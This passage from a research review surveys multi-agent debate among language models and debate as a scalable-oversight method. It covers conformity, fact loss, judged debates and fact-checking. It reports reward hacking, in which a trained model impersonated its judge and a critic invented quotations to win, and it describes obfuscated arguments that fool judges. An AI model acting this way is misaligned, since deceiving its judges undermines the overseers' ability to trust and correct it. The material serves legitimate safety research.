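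Agents that only follow the majority add nothing to a vote, but some evidence suggests that GPT-4o did more than follow the majority. When at least one other copy of the model had the right answer, copies with a wrong answer adopted it 33% of the time after seeing the others' choices. Copies with a right answer gave it up for another copy's wrong one 24% of the time. These rates exclude copies that changed their answers on rereading, and they adjust for how many others shared the copy's first answer.

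### Large gains on logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found much larger gains on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. They first proposed a full solution, then discussed one player at a time and revised their answer for that player. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17% to 69% with four players and from 3% to 36% with eight.

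These puzzles suit debate because an agent can check any proposed solution against the statements, but the gains probably overstate how much exchanging arguments helped. On four-player puzzles, the average agent solved 35% alone, about twice as many as the initial vote. The agents voted on each player separately, which can combine parts of different solutions into one that doesn't work. No comparison group went through the players one by one without reading other agents' arguments. A stronger model could also break ties at the end.

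In the debates, models differed widely in how often they left a wrong majority. When an agent shared the majority's wrong view of a player, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its groups. When the majority was right, every model that agreed with it stayed right more than 97% of the time.

Some early disagreement helped. The agents finished with about 8.5 percentage points more roles right on puzzles where they had no clear majority at the start, after adjusting for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. A second pass through the players had no significant effect, and neither did letting agents see each other's stated confidence.

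### Changes in tone without changes in choice

Qian's agents, by contrast, hardly changed their choices. Groups of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. For each reply, Qian told the agent to seek common ground, told it to test the other's position hard, or gave no instruction about tone.

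The agents strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71 to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 10 to 19% under the hostile one. Yet 92.2 to 96.6% of their final choices matched their initial ones. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other, the second agent changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in normal debates.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results are about persuasion, not accuracy. The agents may also have had little reason to switch, since they strongly agreed with 65 to 92% of messages even without an instruction about tone. When agents were challenged and strongly agreed with the challenge, they changed their choice in 55 to 100% of cases, depending on the group, though each group's figure comes from 20 replies or fewer.

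### True facts that drop out

Discussion can also remove true information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents moral dilemmas from Reddit and news stories about public issues. They split the background of each case into short facts and marked the ones whose omission could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position.

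After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the marked facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer. The loss depended on the model, the subject and which agents read each other's answers. Discussion caused much of the loss. On news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the marked facts when all the agents read each other's answers, but only 19% when they went through three rounds without seeing them.

Any summary leaves out facts, which doesn't make it false, but the loss matters more if it leads to worse conclusions. Wan and colleagues took uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with the full background, and found that groups judged 19.2% of them wrongly after discussion. This figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the groups could not do better than a model that had judged every selected case correctly, and because agents in these discussions usually start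 with only part of the background.

Common remedies did little to preserve facts. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but barely changed how many facts they retained. Mixing models also helped little. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the marked news facts, while groups using only one of these models averaged 53 to 56%.

False information can spread in the same discussions. In another test, one agent argued from an invented version of a news story, and 59% of the groups' final answers repeated some of the misinformation. GPT-4.1 had identified every false story when given the whole article for comparison.

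These findings complicate the 2023 results on biographies, in which doubtful claims dropped out during debate. Wan and colleagues' agents also dropped true and important facts, and the facts they kept tended to be more general than the ones they dropped.

### Mixed groups, chosen readers and confidence

In the master's dissertation *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) reports better results from debates among different models. Four models, ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered 100 TruthfulQA questions and had to point out mistakes in one another's answers. Their scores generally rose over four rounds and moved closer together. Scores did not rise in this way when the criticism was irrelevant, when each model revised alone, or when all four agents were copies of one model.

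Pecher compared the models with their own first answers rather than with a vote, so weaker models may have adopted the stronger ones' answers. The results on ten questions examined more closely fit this explanation. After the debate, the three smaller models each answered one to three more questions correctly than when they revised alone, while the largest answered one fewer. But ten questions are too few to settle this, and two of the models already differed by one question before the debate began.

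In the transcripts, agents with the right answer sometimes gave in to a wrong majority. When a question asked for the exact words spoken to the mirror in Disney's *Snow White*, the agents didn't address each other's points, because they had nothing to reason from. This example supports the expectation that debate helps less with recalled facts than with problems that agents can work through.

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce conformity by training a controller to choose whose answers each agent reads and how random that agent's next answer is. On four question-answering tests with Qwen3-8B, ordinary debate averaged 65.5%, a vote 68.2%, and debate with the controller 73.7%. The researchers blame conformity for the weakness of ordinary debate, which is plausible but hard to confirm from accuracy scores. The controller also learned from questions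 with known answers, an advantage that neither the vote nor ordinary debate had.

Another possible remedy is to give more weight to agents that assign high probabilities to the words they write. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested whether this confidence reflects the quality of the reasoning. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for an essay's score, another criticized the argument, and GPT-5 mini graded both. The correlation between confidence and grade, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, averaged 0.34 for the agent making the case and 0.18 for the critic. Both figures are on the high side, because Keramati and colleagues tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest correlations.

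Confidence may therefore be least useful for judging critics, whose objections can lead others to abandon correct answers. But the experiment covered only essay scoring, so there is no result on factual accuracy yet. Keramati and colleagues plan to test math and factual questions.

### Why some agents yield and others barely move

Copies of a model in Hao and colleagues' study changed about half their answers after reading one another's reasoning, while Qian's agents kept more than 90% of theirs. This is partly because Qian included every question, while Hao and colleagues measured changes only on questions where the copies had already disagreed. Many of the first answers to those questions were probably guesses. Qian's agents also expressed strong agreement in most replies unless told to be hostile.

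Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers and how debate affects their scores. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reread them alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, debate changed the score of three copies of GPT-4o-mini by less than a point on every test, while three copies of Llama lost 3 to 4 points on each. The differences also depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral were far less likely than Llama to abandon right answers on school math, but not on every test.

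Prompts can make agents change more of their answers even when no other agent is involved. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. But Qian's instructions about tone affected what agents wrote much more than the answers they chose.

In the controlled tests, the majority has the clearest effect on an agent's answer. An agent is most likely to give up a right answer when it is unsure, the prompt invites it to reconsider, and several others agree on a different answer. It is most likely to keep its answer when the others share it, even if they are all wrong.

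Hao and colleagues discouraged agents from adopting others' answers, without using any information about which answers were right. The agents abandoned fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

### How the 2023 explanation holds up

Later evidence supports Du and colleagues' idea that copies of a model disagree mainly where the model is guessing. On questions where copies of GPT-4o disagreed, their first answers were right only 37% of the time, and many of those answers changed even when the copies received no new information. The idea also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that logic puzzles without an initial majority ended with more correct roles.

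Less evidence supports the idea that debate moves guesses toward the truth. GPT-4o somewhat favored right answers when another copy supplied one. But some copies kept their answers after rereading them and after seeing the others' choices, and switched to another copy's answer only when they also saw the reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. In Wynn and colleagues' study, agents also abandoned more right answers than they gained.

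In 49% of the cases where a copy of GPT-4o reread its wrong answer and kept it, none of the other copies had a right answer it could adopt.

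## Debates decided by a judge who knows less

Studies of judged debate measure the judge's accuracy. Experimenters usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, and the judge knows less than either of them. A good result shows that people or weaker models can find the truth with help from stronger models, but not that the stronger models have become more truthful.

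### The bet that lies are hard to defend

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train models. Two copies of a model debate, and training rewards whatever the winner did, so the model gets better at winning. This makes it more honest only if honest arguments tend to win, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an experimental question, and the answer may differ between settings.

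Debate is promising in theory because a short debate can settle a question whose full proof is too long for the judge to read. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge has time to check only one number. A debater gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in two and gives new counts. After about 30 of these steps, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it.

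The same idea has a compact mathematical form. Let $H$ be the judge, $q$ the question, $x$ the first debater's argument and $y$ the opponent's reply. The first debater can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that some argument convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that with enough turns and perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call the result an analogy, because real models don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

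Irving and colleagues' one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels of each image. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about what they looked like. The researchers consider this restriction essential, since two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin flip if the judge never sees the coin. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

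### Hiding a story from the judge

Later experiments with language used quotations in place of pixels. The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Only the debaters can read the text. One argues for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Both can quote the text, and software marks each quotation that matches it, so the judge can trust the marked quotations but not what the debaters say about them.

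*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes an example debate about why a family is travelling through space. One debater argues they are missionaries and quotes a plan to build up a community. The other argues they want to make money and quotes the grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, so the judge still has to work out which one answers the question.

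The first experiments of this kind found that arguments did not help the judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write one argument for each answer and recruited 194 online workers as judges. The judges could see the story, but had only 90 seconds to look at its roughly 5,000 words. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and selected extracts. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not improve accuracy.

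One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a counter-argument on each side in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

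Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got the first clearly positive result. They hid the story completely, recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges reported a probability for each answer and received the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who is certain and wrong loses heavily under this rule, and one who keeps asking for more rounds loses a little each time.

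Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser had an even chance of arguing for the right answer. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the story would have scored only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates started.

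The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 reused quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points. It was also worse than people at persuading judges of a wrong answer. When GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They did this partly by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model call rated most persuasive. The table shows the judge's accuracy (%) in both studies.

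| Debaters and judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (2023) | not measured | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 debating, people judging (2023) | not measured | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, people judging (2024) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo debating, a model judging (2024) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy on average. In the 2024 study, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. A single adviser raised human judges' accuracy by 18 points, so much of their improvement came from hearing about the story at all. A single adviser raised the model judge's accuracy by only 6 points, so adding an opponent mattered much more for the model. A model judge given the full text scored 92.5%, compared with 76% through debate.

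### When the judge can see everything the debaters see

Debate can easily help a judge who can't read the story, because that judge has to rely on the debaters for information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro debating and four different models judging.

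On the three sets with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when it answered directly without the article. But every judge did better still when it read the article itself. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, which included the exam questions in MMLU and the common falsehoods in TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than when it answered directly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

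This limits what the hidden-text results can show about factual accuracy. They are good evidence that opposing debaters will bring out the relevant passages of a document the judge hasn't read, but much weaker evidence that a judge can use a debate to check a claim about the world, such as a birthday a model states from memory, when the debaters have no verified text to quote.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges were part of the problem, because developers train models to answer questions directly and not to assess debates. But they also found that reducing the number of rounds from three to one made no significant difference, although the theory behind debate relies on back-and-forth.

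### Why a single adviser is a weak comparison

Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. A judge who always believes the adviser will therefore score 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this rule to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is. An adviser that chose its own answers would usually be right more than half the time.

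An experiment on COVID-19 claims shows how much the rule matters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Each person judged whether claims were true, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The model argued from supplied references, either as two debaters or as a single adviser. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after.

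| Judges | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate scored 10 points higher overall. The difference was 15 points for people with mainstream views, but for skeptics it was less than 5 points and not statistically significant.

The result depends on how often the adviser was wrong. From the detailed figures that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and about 37% of the time after hearing one who was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability $r$, the judges' expected accuracy is

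$$84r + 37(1-r)$$

in percent. At $r = 0.5$ this gives the observed 60%. It passes debate's 70.1% once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, since people might trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, but it shows that a fairly reliable adviser could help people more than a debate would.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 by looking at cases in which the adviser, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, debate had no overall advantage. Judges did better with an adviser than with a debate on the hidden-text questions, and about equally well with either on the others. When the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges caught the mistake much more often in a debate than with an adviser, but they were slightly less accurate in debates when it had chosen correctly. For training, catching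 mistakes may matter more, because a judge who misses them rewards the model for being wrong.

Arnesen and colleagues tried another fair comparison, which they call double consultancy. Two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge reads both, but neither adviser sees what the other wrote. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both sides, and little from the debaters' replies to each other.

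### What judges and debaters already believe

In the hidden-text experiments, judges start with almost no opinion because they have never heard of the characters. But people often have opinions about factual questions that matter to them. Rahman and colleagues found that when human judges began with the right verdict and an adviser argued against it, they kept it only 49% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or that it only supported exploratory research. Two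 copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements, and each judge read one debate.

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of judges who consulted a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less certain. The debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. With about 100 people in each experiment, the 9-point gap in final accuracy is only a little more than one standard error. The debate group did only moderately better than chance, even after reading arguments by a very capable model.

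After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

The debaters may have views too. Someone who sincerely defends a false claim isn't lying, so Irving and colleagues' bet doesn't imply that the claim will be hard to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate what a debater believes from what is true. They asked four models for their positions on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. A model's belief here means only a stable answer of this kind.

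The models won more often when they argued for their own positions, which supports the bet. But when a model compared pairs of arguments outside a debate, it rated those written against the writer's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The models also tended to choose the judge's side over their own when given a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. None of these questions had a right answer, so the study could not measure whether judges reached the truth. The results do suggest that a debater free to choose its side may pick the one the judge already favors.

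### Newer models as judges

Replacing human judges with models makes debate cheap enough for training, but the 2026 results are mixed. In the Claude Opus 4.5 debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with model judges, so a few changes this large would be unsurprising even if debate had no effect. They also let groups of judges discuss a debate or vote on it. Weighted voting helped people most, raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no group method significantly helped the models.

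In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic was free to agree or disagree, so neither side was forced to defend a wrong answer. The judge could see the whole problem. They compared this setup with one in which an adviser defended its own solution without a critic.

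Debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, rose by 14 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 16 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. Debate made essentially no difference in the other two pairings. Where it helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

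Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them, and not in the others. They tested only five pairings, so this is a hypothesis more than a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that added math problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) put more emphasis on the judge's ability, which they say has to be above a certain level.

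The critic's first objection supplied nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. This agrees with the findings on double consultancy and the number of rounds. A second opinion helps a judge, but there is little evidence so far that a long argument helps more. The two models also don't necessarily have to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when the models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

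### Training models to win

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate. If training makes debaters more persuasive, judges might find the truth more easily or be easier to fool. Khan and colleagues approximated training by generating many arguments and selecting the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because debaters with the right answer improved more than their opponents. When a single adviser replaced the two debaters, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

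Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction in 2024, across more kinds of questions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a search that kept the debater instructions that won most often and varied them over 15 generations. Judges again became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The paper calls this relatively weak evidence that the best possible debaters would lead judges to the truth.

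Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to debate can make a judge more accurate. They had copies of a small Llama 3 model debate stories that the judge couldn't read, then trained the model to prefer the speeches that left the judge most confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the training never used the right answers. Training advisers to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

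Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether debate training made the model's own answers more accurate, whereas the studies above measured the judge's accuracy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the model wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the other, a critic trained from the same model argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided.

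Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or making similar comments about the verdict. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. Stable accuracy probably matters more in practice than the gain of about 2 points in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

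The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. The researchers think debate training will lead to this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the debaters.

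Math also favors debate, because the critic can find a flawed step in a solution. The researchers caution that judges may find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions with less clear answers. The experiment is good evidence that a critic can protect training against an easily fooled judge, but it did not test whether models recall facts more accurately.

### Arguments whose flaw no one can find

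A skilled debater might win with an obfuscated argument, one so complicated that no one can locate the mistake in it. Such arguments threaten Irving and colleagues' bet because an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to show where the reasoning fails.

Factoring gives a simple example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges, and states that none of the ranges contains a divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but finding out which could take impractically long. If only one is false, challenging one at random succeeds 1% of the time. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, the honest debater can always find the error by recounting each half.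 A judge could settle the factoring example by running the quick test, but most real questions don't have such a test.

Experiments so far show little of this. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, and classed only 4% as confusing even for an attentive judge. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. But the debaters were people with limited time, arguing about short stories. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a stronger dishonest strategy, and that if both sides argued as well as possible, their arguments might be too complex for any judge.

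Theorists have responded by changing the rules of debate. Irving and colleagues' original result lets the honest debater use unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. These rules help when an honest debater can settle the question with a calculation of reasonable length, but not in the factoring example, where finding the false statement is itself too hard.

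In 2025, the same three researchers proposed another version, prover-estimator debate, which Elasky and colleagues describe as an attempt to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator judges how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. If the estimator gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of holding by those estimates, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The guarantee holds only if very small changes in these estimates don't affect the conclusion, and many long arguments may not meet that condition.

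Cross-examination deals with a related trick, in which a debater changes the meaning of a term partway through the debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes how a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point. That copy doesn't know how the argument later developed, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit.

Whether these replies are enough matters for plans to keep a model honest through debate training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on such training: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the model stays honest once it is in use, and the setting tolerates occasional errors. Obfuscated arguments directly challenge the second condition.

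### When truth wins in a formal model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose evaluating a set of debate rules by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. In their simplest model, called a feature debate, the debaters can only reveal individual facts about the world, and the judge sees too few of them to be sure of the answer. The debaters can't lie about these facts, but Kovařík and Carey argue that they can still have reasons to confuse the judge or to stall.

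How much debate helps a judge who knows less depends on the question. Suppose there are ten statements, each equally likely to be true or false, and the debaters can reveal whether four of them are true. If the question is whether all ten are true and the right answer is no, the honest debater wins by revealing one false statement. If the question is whether the number of true statements is even, revealing four gives the honest debater no advantage, because the chances stay at 50% until all ten are revealed.

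The judge's reasoning matters too. Suppose the question is again whether all ten facts are true, but this time they all are. The judge sees four true facts. A judge who considers only those will put the chance that the other six are also true at $1/2^6$, or about 1.6%, and choose the wrong answer. A judge who realizes that the other debater would have revealed any false fact will choose correctly.

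The human judges in the hidden-text debates may have reasoned in this second way. Debaters quoted less of the story per round than single advisers did, yet judges were right more often with debaters than with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent had the chance to refute it but didn't.

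## Fact-checking with evidence supplied

Fact-checking tests usually supply evidence. The models are given a claim, such as "Tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP", and decide whether documents or search results support it. A model that never stored the size of Kenya's tourism industry can still answer correctly if the evidence includes the figure, and a second agent can point to a line that the first one missed. Every agent can usually read the evidence, unlike in the hidden-text debates, where only the debaters could read the source.

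Supplied evidence also makes gains harder to interpret. If a system searches the web, holds a debate and beats a model answering from memory, the search alone may explain the difference. A fair comparison therefore has to give both systems the same evidence and the same amount of compute.

### The same passages for every method

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organizations have investigated. For each claim, every method received the same packet, usually of eight short passages, and could not search for more. Some passages contained the annotators' notes on that claim, and the rest contained notes on other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

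The researchers compared a single judge and a vote of five with a procedure they call a Tribunal, which works in five steps:

1. An advocate proposes findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the passages.
2. A challenger, who hasn't seen the advocate's findings, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, also with quotations.
3. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the passage it cites.
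4. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or which side they are meant to help, and decides what each one establishes.
5. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, and works out the verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepts none, the Tribunal abstains.

This setup tests whether dividing the work into opposing roles helps, but it isn't multi-agent debate in the usual sense because the advocate and challenger never answer each other. The table shows the main results for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. A claim counts as decided if the verdict was anything other than "not enough information".

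| Method | Right (of 300) | Decided | Right when decided (%) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9B | 186 | 203 | 75 | 3,754 |
| One judge, 27B | 156 | 146 | 81 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, replaced by the Tribunal where it reached a verdict | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 |

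The vote and the combination of judge and Tribunal differed by only one correct claim, at a similar cost. Each scored about 3 points higher than the single judge. So with the evidence held constant, assigning roles helped about as much as asking the same model five times and taking a vote.

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. Pavlíček and colleagues tried six assignments of models to roles, and the Tribunal alone got between 153 and 164 claims right. The sample also limited it to a practical maximum of about 255, because the correct verdict for 45 claims was "conflicting evidence", which the Tribunal almost never returns.

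Some of the abstentions were avoidable. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on the claim about Kenya, although three passages put tourism's share of GDP at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges correctly refuted the claim. In one Tribunal, both proposers quoted these figures and the auditor agreed that they contradicted the claim. But the program required a numerical comparison to cover a period stated in the claim, and this claim didn't state one.

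The 27B judge's low score has a similar cause. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the passage as sufficient, as the annotators had, but the 27B judge did not.

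This is weak evidence that small models check facts better, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of all the models and switched off their written reasoning. The larger judge was also right slightly more often when it did decide.

### The reader matters more than the advocates

Argument doesn't seem to drive the Tribunal's verdicts. Changing the models that propose findings changed whether the verdict was right on only 8 to 10% of claims, while replacing the auditor with one of a different size did so on 19 to 20%. The first figure is about the same as the difference between the 9B judge and the vote, which came from rereading the passages in a different order. In one version, using Nemotron as the challenger did no visible harm, although it got only 99 claims right as a judge.

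The Tribunal therefore behaves much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time, which also explains its effect on the 27B judge. Replacing that judge's verdicts with the Tribunal's raised its score by 6.7 to 10 points. The largest gain came from pairing the 27B model with a 9B auditor that gave definite verdicts more often, but that pairing got 186 claims right, the same number as the 9B judge alone. Every version of the Tribunal also overturned six to eight of the judge's correct verdicts.

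Using an auditor from another company's model family did not make the errors more independent. The 27B Qwen judge and the auditor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, also found that the choice of judge matters. They had models write arguments for and against a claim, with no documents supplied. Accuracy was substantially higher when a 70-billion-parameter model judged the arguments than when the model that wrote them did. The larger judge may have known more of the answers.

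Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested debate over fixed evidence. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert. They judged 1,950 examples from six collections, read each other's arguments and answered again. Depending on the collection, the panel scored from 4.4 points below to 8.5 points above a single copy of GPT-5 mini. These gaps don't measure the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge used different models. On the collection where the panel had its largest lead over GPT-5 mini, it scored 1.3 points below a reasoning model.

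In the transcripts, the agents' second-round arguments were usually very close in meaning to their first-round ones. The panel differed from the single judge mainly in strictness. On one collection, it accepted 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for GPT-5 mini, with almost no change on unsupported ones. On another, it caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones. Ji concludes that the agents mostly moved the threshold for accepting a claim and found little new in the evidence. That fits the results, though two different models could also differ in strictness without any debate.

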